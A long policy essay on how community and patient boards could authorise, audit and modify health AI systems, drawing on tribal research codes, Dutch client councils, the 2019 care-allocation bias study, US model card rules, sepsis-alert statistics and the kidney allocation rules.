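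Sovereignty also has geographical limits. Under American law, a tribe generally has little civil authority over outsiders on land that outsiders own, unless they have an agreement with the tribe or its members. This helps explain why the Navajo code required applicants to accept the jurisdiction of the nation's courts. A tribe would find it much harder to exercise authority over a developer that signs nothing and runs its software from another state.

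The Navajo moratorium on genetic research shows how far such a power can go. In August 2001, a Navajo Nation Council committee told the board to prohibit genetic studies until the nation had a policy on them, according to *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services and Naabik’íyáti’* (2024), a Council bill introduced in November 2024. In 2002 the nation adopted a formal moratorium, to last until it had amended its research code. Begay, Garrison and colleagues report that Indigenous people, including the Navajo, had raised concerns about a lack of benefits, misuse of DNA samples, a lack of consultation and disregard for traditional knowledge in genetic research.

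The moratorium was meant to be temporary, but the 2024 bill treated it as still in force 22 years after it began. The Navajo Nation did not set up a working group to write the policy until 2018, and the pandemic then interrupted the group's meetings. The bill proposed to re-establish the group. Elected politicians imposed the moratorium, and the board carried it out. It had a condition for ending but no deadline, so little forced a decision. It also kept Navajo people out of studies that might have helped them, though that loss is hard to weigh given Begay and colleagues' concern about the lack of benefits.

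These boards' powers cover research, which limits their use against health AI. A university would need a permit to test a sepsis alert on Navajo patients, but a hospital that bought the same alert for routine care might not. However, the 1995 code allowed the board to treat quality checks, chart reviews and programme evaluations as research. It is unclear whether a tribal board has used its permit power on a health AI system.

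### When somebody else holds the data

Health AI needs data, so a community that controls the data has some power over the system. That power weakens once the material leaves the community, as the Havasupai Tribe learned. Around 1990, two Arizona State University researchers collected hundreds of blood samples from tribal members in connection with diabetes research, according to a joint press release by the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010). According to the university's Embryo Project Encyclopedia, researchers also used the samples without the participants' knowledge to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, which are taboo subjects in Havasupai culture.

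The tribe and some of its members sued, and the two sides settled in April 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) reports a payment of $700,000 to 41 members. The university also returned the samples, and the regents promised to work with the tribe on health and education. No review board ordered any of this. The settlement also left the legal question undecided, so another tribe in the same position would have no ruling to rely on. The Tohono O'odham code addresses the problem in advance by requiring researchers to agree to return samples on demand, keep a list of where each one is and obtain the board's written approval before passing any on.

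Returning a sample is easier than undoing a model's training. Deleting a community's records doesn't change a sepsis model that has already been trained on them. Kakraba and colleagues favour federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. A hospital can then refuse the next round of training, but the existing model retains the effects of earlier rounds. Once deployed, the model runs on new data from the hospital's own patients, which a community can withhold only if it controls the hospital's records or has an agreement about their use.

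Several sets of principles try to give communities this kind of control:

- **OCAP** stands for ownership, control, access and possession, and comes from First Nations in Canada. Ownership is a community's relationship to its information, while possession means physically holding it. The Havasupai case shows why the two differ, since the university had the samples.
- **CARE** stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, promotes these principles for the use of Indigenous data.
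- **EGAP** stands for engagement, governance, access and protection. The Black Health Equity Working Group published this framework in Ontario in 2021 for health data from Black communities. It calls for communities to take part in decisions about the collection, analysis and use of their data.

None of the three can by itself compel a hospital to do anything. OCAP has the most practical force where a First Nation stores its own data, because outsiders then have to ask for it and accept the First Nation's terms. Elsewhere, the principles are binding only when a contract, research permit or law includes them. EGAP is harder to make binding because Black communities in Ontario have no government of their own that could pass such a law or issue such a permit. It is unclear whether any of the three has ever forced a deployer to switch off a health AI system.

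### Medicaid councils that can only advise

Medicaid, which insures Americans on low incomes, has patient councils with no binding power. A 2024 federal rule requires every state to have a Beneficiary Advisory Council made up of current or former Medicaid patients, their relatives and their carers. Some council members also sit on a broader advisory committee with doctors, insurers and other groups. The state agency appoints the members and must respond to the committee's recommendations, but doesn't have to follow them.

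These councils are closer to a community board in membership than the tribal research boards are, but they have far less power. If a state introduced a new score to decide which Medicaid patients get home care, the council could object, but the agency could publish a reply and start using the score anyway. In a comparable dispute, a Dutch council could object in writing and would have a strong argument that the decision was void.

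### Clauses that protect a board

A board needs protection against being abolished when it annoys its deployer. The Dutch law allows an institution to dissolve a council only if the council persistently fails to represent the institution's clients, and either the council consents or the commission finds that there is no other reasonable solution. A hospital could copy this rule in its bylaws, provided that any amendment to the clause also requires the community board's consent. Such rules cannot stop a legislature from abolishing a board, as Parliament did with England's community health councils in 2003.

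Boards can also close without anybody abolishing them. About 4% of respondents to the Dutch survey reported a dissolution at their institution, and several local councils had closed because they couldn't find enough members. One council dissolved itself after receiving too little information, and the respondent later regretted that the council had not taken the matter to an independent body. A useful extra clause would forbid the hospital to introduce new AI tools while too many patient seats are vacant, which would give it a reason to help fill them.

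A board's funding needs similar protection. Dutch institutions must pay the reasonable costs of their client councils, including training and independent support, and can fix an annual budget only with the council's agreement. But the two sides can disagree about which costs are reasonable, and an AI board that needs an analyst will cost more than most client councils. A fixed share of the deployer's AI spending would be harder to dispute and would grow with the board's workload. For example, a board that received 3% of a $5 million AI budget would have $150,000 a year.

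Emergency exceptions are the easiest way around a consent right, because the deployer usually decides what counts as an emergency. Dutch institutions can cite weighty reasons, but they have to persuade the commission first. A hospital facing a new infection may not have time for that. A narrow exception could let it start using a tool at once if it notifies the board within 24 hours and explains why. Permission would lapse after 14 days unless the board extended it, and the hospital could not use the exception again for the same tool. The clause should also cover software updates, since a developer might bundle an urgent security fix with changes to the model.

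### Should an unelected board overrule managers?

One argument against letting patients on a community board overrule managers is that the patients may answer to nobody, while managers answer to a governing board, to regulators and, in public systems, to elected politicians. If the patients block a good sepsis alert and people die, the hospital will probably face the lawsuits, not the board members. On this view, the people who carry the responsibility should make the decision, and patients should advise them.

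An unelected board can draw its authority from the elected body that gave it power. The Dutch parliament and the Tohono O'odham Legislative Council are both elected, and each decided that managers or researchers should need somebody else's consent. A board that rests on bylaws has a weaker claim, because its authority comes only from the managers' own superiors, who can also abolish it. Patients don't elect hospital managers either, and a private insurer's managers answer mainly to its owners, but this doesn't give the board a mandate.

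The two systems also hold their boards to account, in opposite ways. A commission or court can override a Dutch council's refusals, though the institution can hardly get rid of the council. Elected leaders can remove members of the Tohono O'odham board, whose decisions no court can overturn. The objection is hard to answer for a board subject to neither check. If the deployer controls the check, the board is again only advisory.

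These replies don't settle who bears the consequences when a board wrongly refuses a useful tool. They also depend on the board knowing what patients want. Hofman and colleagues found that Dutch councils generally did little to consult the people they represent, and had particular trouble reaching outpatients and people with dementia. A council that hasn't asked its patients about a sepsis alert has a much weaker case for overruling the doctors who want it.

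## The power to audit: what a lay board must be able to see and test

Even a board with firm legal authority depends on the hospital and the developer for information. The hospital knows which systems it runs and what happened to its patients, and the developer knows how the software works. If either answers slowly or leaves things out, the board may approve or halt a system for the wrong reasons.

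A board's audit starts with a complete inventory of the AI systems in use. The board then obtains documents on each system's purpose and testing, and reviews local results for each group of patients, complaints, and cases where staff overrode the software. An independent analyst checks all of this, and the board publishes a report. The deployer or developer can withhold information at every step, so the board needs a right or contract term that secures access at each one.

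### What researchers found when they had the data

The care-allocation score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how much audits depend on access. Large American health systems used it to choose patients for extra help. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for their doctors' input.

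*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, compared these scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

The software accurately predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as its developer intended. Black and white patients with equal scores later had similar costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care than on that of equally sick white patients, and the software ranked them as less needy. A hospital that checked the score only against later spending would not have detected this bias.

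The researchers calculated that without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the people put forward automatically, instead of 17.7%. They told the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which removed more than four fifths of the bias on one measure. These results show whom a corrected score would select, but not whether anyone became healthier as a result.

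*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original analysis covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The researchers were academics who had no power to order a correction and depended on the manufacturer's cooperation. A board can assemble the same data they did: each patient's score, the cost of that patient's care, and a measure of illness that did not come from the score. Outsiders seldom have this much access. Obermeyer's team explains in the study's opening, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that researchers without a system's training data, target and method can only guess why a disparity arises.

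### Finding every system

A board can't ask about software it has never heard of, and the people who compile the inventory may honestly leave things out. A 2017 Seattle law made the city publish a master list of its surveillance technologies. The staff who carried it out considered none of them algorithmic, although several used machine learning, for example to recognise faces. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a "crisis of legibility". Staff had focused on what data the technologies collected and overlooked what the technologies did with it.

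Hospitals could easily make the same mistake. A risk score may arrive in a routine update to the electronic record, or a department may rank its waiting list with a spreadsheet formula that nobody thinks of as AI. The board's founding document should therefore define the inventory by function, to include any software or formula that scores, ranks, sorts or recommends something about patients. To check the inventory, the analyst also needs access to purchasing records and the list of active functions in the electronic record. It would help to penalize omissions by treating any missing system as unapproved and requiring the hospital to stop using it until the board has looked at it.

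### Documents, and the end of the American model card rule

For each system, the board needs to know exactly what the software predicts, which patients the developer tested it on, how often it was wrong, and which uses the developer warns against. The description of the prediction needs to be precise, because "risk" could mean the risk of dying, of coming back to hospital or of costing a lot of money.

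Developers often don't disclose which variables their scores use or how they weight them. The health records company Epic, for example, does not publish this information for its Health Composite Score, according to *Integrating quantitative biometrics and automated risk stratification for ophthalmic surgical triage*.

For a short time, a US federal rule required developers of certified electronic record software to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. These are the contents of a model card, a structured summary of how a developer built and tested a model, including whether it checked for bias. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies the software, finalised the rule in December 2023. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare payment programme. Patients had no right to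 see the source attributes. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that the rule opened the information to "a limited set of identified users", so a community board would have had to get it from the hospital.

In December 2025, about a year after the first hospitals got access, ONC proposed to drop the requirement. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at any source attribute, and that developers reported most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background. The agency had once estimated that openness would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone by helping hospitals choose better models, but it now found no sign of such benefits. It also accepted that the rule was uneven, because it applied to developers of certified records but not to the many other companies that sell health AI.

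The wider package drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the model card requirement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did too. In a letter described in HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026), he cited the 2019 finding of racial bias and argued that hospitals would find it harder to obey anti-discrimination law without the cards.

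ONC retreated on many other parts of the package, but its final rule, published on 28 October 2026, still removes the source attributes, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the work of vetting AI would shift onto them. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it has not committed to new disclosure duties.

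ONC's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had to publish how often users opened the documents. Still, a model card does little good unless someone has the time and training to read it, and on most wards no one does. A board with its own analyst would be much better placed to read it than a nurse in the middle of a shift.

American boards will now have to get these documents through the purchase contract. *SMART*, a template for clinical model cards, gives them a ready list of what to ask for. *SMART* has seven sections, with fields for the intended use and its limits, the patients in the development data, performance, benefits and risks, and plans for monitoring. A hospital could attach the template to every contract with one more sentence: *the hospital may not use, and need not pay for, a system whose developer refuses these documents to the board's analyst.*

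### A gap between two groups of patients

The developer's documents describe patients elsewhere, so the board also needs results from its own hospital. The hospital can hide a problem by reporting a single average or by saying that it never broke the figures down by group. To prevent this, the board needs a right to the underlying counts for each group on a fixed schedule, and the hospital needs a duty to produce them if they don't exist.

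Suppose that in one year a hospital treats 600 sepsis patients from group A and 150 from group B. (The figures are invented.) Its sepsis alert catches 420 in group A, or 70%, and 84 in group B, or 56%. If it also caught 70% in group B, it would catch 105 patients there, 21 more than it does.

The gap is 14 percentage points, but some of it could be luck. The usual margin of error for a difference between two percentages is:

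1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 600 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 150) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 points

This gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 23 points. The true gap could be modest or very large, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the observed gap, and the board has good reason to act.

Now suppose the hospital reports every quarter, or has only a quarter as many patients. The percentages are the same, but the margin of error doubles, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. The interval now runs from about −3 to 31 points and includes zero. A manager could correctly tell the board that there is "no statistically significant difference" between the groups, even though the alert would still be missing nearly half the sepsis cases in group B.

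If the true gap is 14 points, one quarter's data has about a 35% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, compared with about 88% for a full year's. A board that looked at each quarter separately would usually miss a serious problem. More data on group A would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even unlimited data on group A would reduce the full-year margin only from 8.7 points to 7.9.

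The easiest improvement is to review the last twelve months each quarter instead of the last three. The small hospital would still need four years to match the large one, and the developer might well have changed the software by then. Small hospitals can pool their results with others that run the same version. They can also require the developer to repeat the analysis across all its customers, much as the manufacturer of the care-allocation score did with its national data.

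The board should also decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate. If the limit is 10 points, an interval of −3 to 31 does not show that the alert meets it, because the true gap could be three times the limit. The result is inconclusive, so the board's rules have to say whether the alert keeps running until the gap is better known. Hospitals will usually want to keep it running, and they may be right if it saves lives in both groups.

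Comparing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. A board that makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't really differ has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. It makes sense to check a surprising result in new data before acting on it, unless waiting would put patients at serious risk.

The counts can also mislead if the hospital includes only cases in which a doctor diagnosed sepsis, because they then omit patients whom both the alert and the doctors missed. The analyst should be able to look for these patients among those who died or went to intensive care with an infection. The board also needs the number of false alarms in each group, because lowering the alert threshold for everyone might narrow the gap but overwhelm nurses with warnings.

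### Complaints and overrides

Complaints and overrides can reveal problems that the figures do not show. An override happens when a clinician dismisses an alert or an insurer's reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. The hospital can keep these from the board by not recording them, or by treating them as confidential information about staff. A board can ask for overrides by ward, reason and patient group, without staff names, and ask what later happened to the patients. Frequent overrides may mean that the alert is poor, or that it is good but staff have stopped paying attention to it.

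*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Rahimzadeh, 2026) reports discussions of AI at the Texas Medical Center in Houston among 19 clinicians, developers, administrators, patient advocates and others. Participants cited Epic's sepsis model as a failure, saying that poor testing across different settings led to alarm fatigue and could make staff distrust later tools. They also reported weak auditing and little patient involvement. These are the opinions of a small group in one city, but the participants work with the tools.

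A board learns much less from complaints about a care-allocation score, because patients receive no refusals. Even when people do complain, an organisation may settle each case separately and miss a recurring error. The board should therefore receive complaints sorted by system. It also needs the software's logs to be kept until it can examine them. The EU's six-month minimum is too short for a yearly audit, so the contract should require at least two years.

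### The analyst's own tests

The board's analyst should be able to run new queries on the hospital's data, using the hospital's secure computers, without getting each one approved by the team that runs the software. Otherwise, the hospital can stall by calling a request too broad or taking weeks to answer it. A deadline of ten working days, with a right of appeal to someone outside the hospital, would make stalling harder.

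The analyst could also test the software directly by submitting two invented patient records that differ in a single detail, such as ethnicity, and comparing the scores. Kusner and Loftus describe a similar experiment with doctors' recommendations in a *Nature* article, but they warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination. With the care-allocation score, for example, two records with the same spending history could have received the same score whatever the patients' race, because the unfairness was already in the spending. Paired records can reveal crude errors, but they can't replace comparing scores with patients' actual health.

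Many software licences forbid customers to test a product in this way, so the hospital has to negotiate permission before it signs, while the developer still wants the sale.

### Public reports and algorithm registers

The audit should produce a report that patients can read. The board has to own the report, because a deployer can otherwise suppress it by delaying approval or marking the awkward parts confidential. The hospital and the developer might get 30 days to correct errors and attach a reply, with no right to block publication.

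Some governments publish algorithm registers, which list and briefly describe the systems they use. These registers are the nearest thing to a standing public report, and the evidence on them comes mostly from outside health care. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city. It listed 18 systems in use, and the study concentrated on Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The eight participants came from the city, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups.

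The register showed that the city had carried out a privacy assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, but it did not include their findings or say who had taken part. Participants also couldn't tell when the assessments were done or whether they applied to the current version of the software. An adviser from one of the civil society groups doubted that complaining would do any good, because the entry didn't explain how the city handled complaints.

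City staff then let the researchers read the rights assessment. The answer to its question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". A freedom of information request would have produced that sentence but no error rate. This is a strong argument for giving a board more than access to existing documents. If nobody has tested a system, the board needs the power to make the deployer test it.

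The study is too small to judge registers in general, and no welfare claimants took part. But its findings are consistent with those of Rotterdam's court of auditors, which, according to de Troya and colleagues, found it unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform. Registers may do more good inside the organisation, since other research they cite suggests that filling one in makes officials take stock of their systems and think about the risks. A hospital register could serve as the board's inventory, provided each entry included error rates by patient group and the date of the last test.

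### Tools for lay auditors

The best-known attempt to equip lay people for this work is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which Katell and colleagues developed with a civil rights organisation and community groups in a large American city. They first intended it for government employees, but the organisation persuaded them to design it for community organisers.

The toolkit has a flowchart for deciding whether a technology is an automated decision system, a list of questions to ask about it, and an interactive demonstration of how facial recognition goes wrong. The questions distinguish technical failure, when a system makes mistakes, from social failure, when it works as designed and still discriminates. The care-allocation score was a social failure, since it predicted costs correctly.

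In feedback during the design work, data scientists wanted full and precise descriptions of the methods, while community members were "easily overwhelmed by such technical language". The team simplified the toolkit repeatedly. The feedback sessions helped make it readable, but the team didn't test whether people find more faults with it than without it. The team also designed it with surveillance technology in mind, not medicine.

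The flowchart and the questions would be the useful parts for a health AI board. A patient who asked "what does this score predict?" and heard "next year's costs" might well have seen the problem with the care-allocation score, but proving it took thousands of linked records and people who could analyse them. Katell and colleagues also found that vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their systems work, and a list of questions does not oblige anyone to answer. Oakland's privacy commission, which advises the city on surveillance technology, has also had documents withheld from it.

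### Trade secrets and privacy

A board rarely needs a model's source code, weights or exact scoring rules. Obermeyer's team, for example, found the bias by comparing scores with patients' health. Developers and insurers have reasonable concerns about disclosure, but these apply mainly to the code, weights and rules. Developers argue that a rival could copy a model if its details became public, and that nobody would then pay to build good software. Insurers can add that doctors who knew exactly how a claims tool scores a bill would learn to write bills that get past it.

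In the few cases where the details of the formula matter, the analyst can examine them under a confidentiality agreement, but that agreement must not cover the results. A developer has a fair claim to keep its formula private, but a much weaker claim to hide from patients that its alert misses 44% of the cases in their group.

Bargaining power is a harder problem. A small hospital that depends on one company for its whole electronic record can't credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, and the company may refuse the terms. After 28 December, a small American hospital negotiating alone will have little bargaining power. Hospitals that buy together have a better chance, as does a national health service.

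Privacy deserves more weight than trade secrecy because it protects the patients the board represents. Board members may be neighbours or colleagues of those patients, and they don't need to see anyone's record to do their job. The hospital can remove names from the records before the analyst sees them, and the analyst can give the board only totals.

An audit by subgroup also requires the hospital to hold data on ethnicity, disability or income, which some patients would prefer not to give. *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research* (Muller, van Delden and van Thiel, 2025) treats health AI research as a form of surveillance and warns of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is later used for another. Its recommended safeguards include community advisory panels, independent review boards and public AI portals, but the paper is a conceptual analysis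 and offers no evidence that they work. For an audit, the practical answer is a written rule against using the subgroup data for anything else, including marketing or decisions about an individual's care.

Privacy and fairness conflict when patient groups are small. If a report shows that a sepsis alert missed two of the three sepsis patients from a small community, people there may know who the patients were. Reports usually leave out any group below a minimum size, often around ten patients, but this hides results for the groups that are easiest to overlook. Pooling data across hospitals makes the groups larger, and patient records can stay at each hospital if they all run the same query and send the board's analyst only the counts.

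## The power to modify: how patients have changed medical algorithms

An audit may show a board that a hospital's sepsis alert misses 44% of the cases in one group of patients. Switching the alert off wouldn't help those patients, and everyone would lose its correct warnings. The board needs a way to have the alert changed instead.

Lay people have rarely had the power to modify medical software. The fullest record comes from the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, where patients, donors and their families hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that sets them. Most changes a health AI board might want are much smaller than rewriting national transplant rules, and a hospital can make some without outside permission.

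### Inputs, threshold, uses and workflow

| What changes | Example for a sepsis alert | Who can normally make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Add a laboratory result, or remove a variable that stands in for ethnicity | The developer, which then has to retrain and retest the model |
| Alert threshold | Raise the alarm at a lower score | The hospital, if the product has an adjustable setting; otherwise the developer |
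| Permitted uses | Stop using the alert on the maternity ward | The hospital can narrow the uses; wider uses may need the developer and a regulator |
| Workflow | Have a specialist nurse check each alert before it reaches the ward | The hospital |

A hospital that built its own alert can make all of these changes itself, although device law may still apply. Workflow changes are usually the quickest. Changes to inputs are the slowest, and removing a variable, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model, doesn't guarantee a fairer result, because other variables may carry the same information. Only the developer can change the inputs or the target, which is what the software predicts. The care-allocation score was corrected by changing its target.

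If the alert is a medical device, the developer can't always change it at a customer's request. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The developer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Karolinska Institutet in Sweden for updating medical AI, cites a similar provision in the EU AI Act, under which developers who document a change in advance can avoid a new conformity assessment.

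Patients have no part in these arrangements between developer and regulator, but a board can still use them. Before the hospital buys the alert, the board can ask which changes the plan covers. If the plan lets hospitals move the threshold within a tested range, a board vote to move it can take effect within days; otherwise, the vote may only start months of work by the developer.

A plan also lets the developer update the alert without the board's agreement, so the purchase contract should require notice of every update, with test results for each patient group. Hospitals in Europe have a further reason not to modify the model itself, because under the AI Act a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties.

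### From request to release

A board could handle a change in six steps:

1. **Request.** A board member, clinician or patient group describes a problem, such as the 44% of missed cases. They don't have to propose a solution.
2. **Options.** The hospital and the developer propose changes within 30 days, and the board's analyst can add others. Leaving the system as it is always counts as an option.
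3. **Simulation.** The analyst runs each option on last year's records and reports the results for each patient group.
4. **Vote.** The board chooses an option and writes down its reasons.
5. **Retest.** The changed alert runs silently on new patients, so that staff don't see its warnings while the analyst compares them with what happened.
6. **Release.** One ward uses the new version first. The hospital keeps the old version ready, and the board sets a date to review the results.

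The analyst's right to add options matters because a hospital that drafts the list alone can leave out anything it dislikes. The retest is needed because a threshold that looked best on last year's patients will often do slightly worse on new ones, since part of its advantage was luck.

### Seventeen false alerts for one more case

The hospital in the earlier example treats 750 sepsis patients a year, and its alert catches 504 of them. Suppose it also produces 2,000 false alerts. The analyst finds that a lower threshold would catch 585 cases but raise the number of false alerts to 3,400. The price of each extra case is:

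(3,400 − 2,000) / (585 − 504) = 1,400 / 81 ≈ 17 false alerts

The board needs to know that the lower threshold would add 17 false alarms for each extra case it catches. A manager who favoured the change could truthfully say that the alert now gives about four false alarms for each case it catches, and that the lower threshold would give about six. Those averages understate the effect of the change because they include the 504 cases the alert already catches, while the board is deciding only about the extra 81.

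Several parts of the question are technical. The analyst has to check whether the 81 cases are real and whether doctors would have spotted them in time anyway. If doctors would have caught half of them, the number of false alerts for each case the change adds would double to about 35. Clinicians can estimate the effects of a false alert. At ten minutes each, 1,400 more of them would take about 233 hours of nursing time a year, and some patients would have needless blood tests or antibiotics.

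The effect on staff is also a technical matter, but a simulation on old records can't measure it. Suppose nurses now act promptly on 90% of correct alerts, or about 454 patients. With the lower threshold, they would have to act promptly on about 78% of correct alerts to help the same number. If the extra alarms pushed the rate below that, fewer patients would be treated in time. A trial on one ward could measure how often nurses act promptly under the lower threshold.

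Whether treating one more patient early is worth 17 false alarms is a value judgement. Lay members have a particular claim to make it because patients suffer both the missed infections and the needless tests. Nurses carry some of the burden too, so the board should hear from them before it votes.

The gap in detection rates between patient groups requires another value judgement. If the lower threshold catches 480 of the 600 cases in group A (80%) and 105 of the 150 in group B (70%), the gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to 10. A lower threshold for group B alone might close it, but the hospital would be treating people differently by group, which some patients would resent and discrimination law may forbid. The board could instead ask the developer to investigate why the model works less well for group B, and use the lower threshold for both groups in the meantime. It could also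 have a specialist nurse screen the weaker alerts, so that 17 false alarms take up less of the ward staff's time.

### Rules for accepting an update

A developer may offer a new version of an algorithm every few months, and a board can't debate each one from scratch. AEGIS is an attempt to set the rules for those decisions in advance. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, it was published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. Newsbeast describes it as a decision aid with no authority to approve anything.

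The framework tests every new version on the same fixed set of patients, whose records the developer never uses for training. The result is one of four decisions:

- **Reject**, if any safety measure falls below its minimum.
- **Clinical review**, if a measure is close to its minimum or the new version is clearly worse than the first approved one.
- **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if the incoming patient data have shifted moderately or a score for fairness or explainability is too low.
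- **Approve**, if none of these applies.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on new patients or if the data have changed drastically. It can go off when a new version is approved, which means that the new version is acceptable and the old one may no longer be safe.

Afdideh and colleagues tried the rules on a sepsis model with the records of 20,336 intensive care patients, 4,067 of whom formed the fixed test set. They retrained the model repeatedly and numbered the versions 0 to 10. Versions 0 to 5 passed. The researchers then deliberately altered the data. Adding patients from a second hospital shifted 41% of the model's inputs, and version 6 got only conditional approval. With badly corrupted data, version 10 caught only 43% of sepsis cases, below the 65% minimum. AEGIS rejected that version and issued an alarm about the one in use, so the simulated hospital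 had no safe version.

The intermediate results in the March 2026 preprint show why somebody has to check such rules. Version 7 caught 70.2% of cases, 2.1 percentage points fewer than the first approved version. The rules allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so version 7 went to clinical review. Version 8 caught 69.7% and should also have gone to review under the stated rule, but the preprint lists it as approved.

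Version 9 is more important for patients. It caught 82.4% of cases, but the share of patients without sepsis who set off a false alarm rose from 4.4% to 14.4%. AEGIS approved it without comment because the rules allowed that share to reach 40% before triggering a review. The approval followed the rules, but they reflected a judgement that false alarms matter little, and a nurse or a patient might have disagreed.

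Afdideh and colleagues call all these limits illustrative and say they did not evaluate the models clinically. They recommend "stakeholder consensus" on how much weight each measure should get, but do not say who the stakeholders are. A community board could fill that role by voting once a year on the minimums and weights, after a simulation like the one for the threshold. The board would then not need to meet for routine approvals. Clinical reviews would go to the board with the clinicians' advice, and an alarm would start the halt procedure.

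### Who had votes on the kidney rules

When a kidney from a dead donor becomes available in the United States, software ranks the patients who could receive it. The ranking combines medical facts, such as blood type, with choices about fairness, such as how much waiting time should count.

Lay people once made similar choices patient by patient. In the early 1960s, the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner had only four dialysis machines, so a lay committee, which included a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among the patients whom doctors considered medically suitable. Few lay bodies have had the power to decide. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that the committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men who supported families. It closed after a public outcry.

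The kidney rules are different because the body that writes them decides on a formula, not on individual patients. That body is the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a private non-profit under federal regulation. The regulation, published in eCFR's *The OPTN*, requires the board to be about half transplant surgeons and physicians and at least a quarter transplant candidates, recipients, donors and family members. The committees that draft policy need only one candidate, recipient, donor or family member.

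These lay members can't normally work in the transplant field, but the board may waive that rule for up to half of them, and it did so in 2012, according to its minutes. An older OPTN description says the board had 41 elected members. A quarter of that, rounded up, is 11 people, and if the board waived the rule for half of them, as few as six would have had no job in the field. Patients therefore had votes on a binding decision, but doctors had about twice as many.

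### The plan to maximise years of life

By 2003 the kidney allocation rules gave waiting time more weight than almost any other factor. Some older patients received kidneys that would outlast them, while some young patients received kidneys that wore out and had to rejoin the waiting list. The board ordered a review, and in 2004 it asked for a study of how to count the survival benefit of each transplant.

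Robinson's *Voices in the Code* covers the next ten years. The first main proposal would have ranked patients by the extra years of life each could expect from a particular kidney. In February 2007, several hundred people discussed it at a hotel in Dallas. In a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson says the first speaker at the Dallas meeting who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease. Grawe argued that the plan could punish people like him for looking after their kidneys, because they would be older when they needed a transplant. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same problem.

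Analysts from a separate non-profit organisation simulated the plan's effects. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have tripled, and the share going to people over 50 would have fallen by about half. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013) compares the main designs:

| Design | Estimated life years gained annually | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
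|---|---|---|
| Maximise life years, with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| Maximise life years | 25,794 | 29% |
| Match by age, with the best kidneys going to those likely to live longest | 15,223 | 46% |
| Match by age only | 14,044 | 45% |
| Give the best kidneys to those likely to live longest (the final choice) | 8,380 | 52% |

The final design was fairer to older patients but gained about 17,400 fewer life years annually than the plain life-years plan. The simulation made this loss clear to the board, but no calculation could settle whether it was justified.

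Robinson says in his talk that the network abandoned the plan after the Dallas meeting, but UNOS (2008), the organisation that ran the network, was still asking patients and professionals for comments on the life-years measure in September 2008, and a second public forum discussed it in St Louis in January 2009. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) also gives a different reason for dropping the plan, which is that a patient's rank could have changed greatly from one kidney to the next and hospitals feared that they couldn't keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Grawe's objection and the hospitals' practical worry both counted against the plan, and the record does not establish which mattered more.

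### Age matching and the final compromise

Participants at the St Louis forum, who included three kidney patient organisations and the professional societies, recommended the simpler idea of giving kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. A February 2011 concept paper proposed this for 80% of kidneys.

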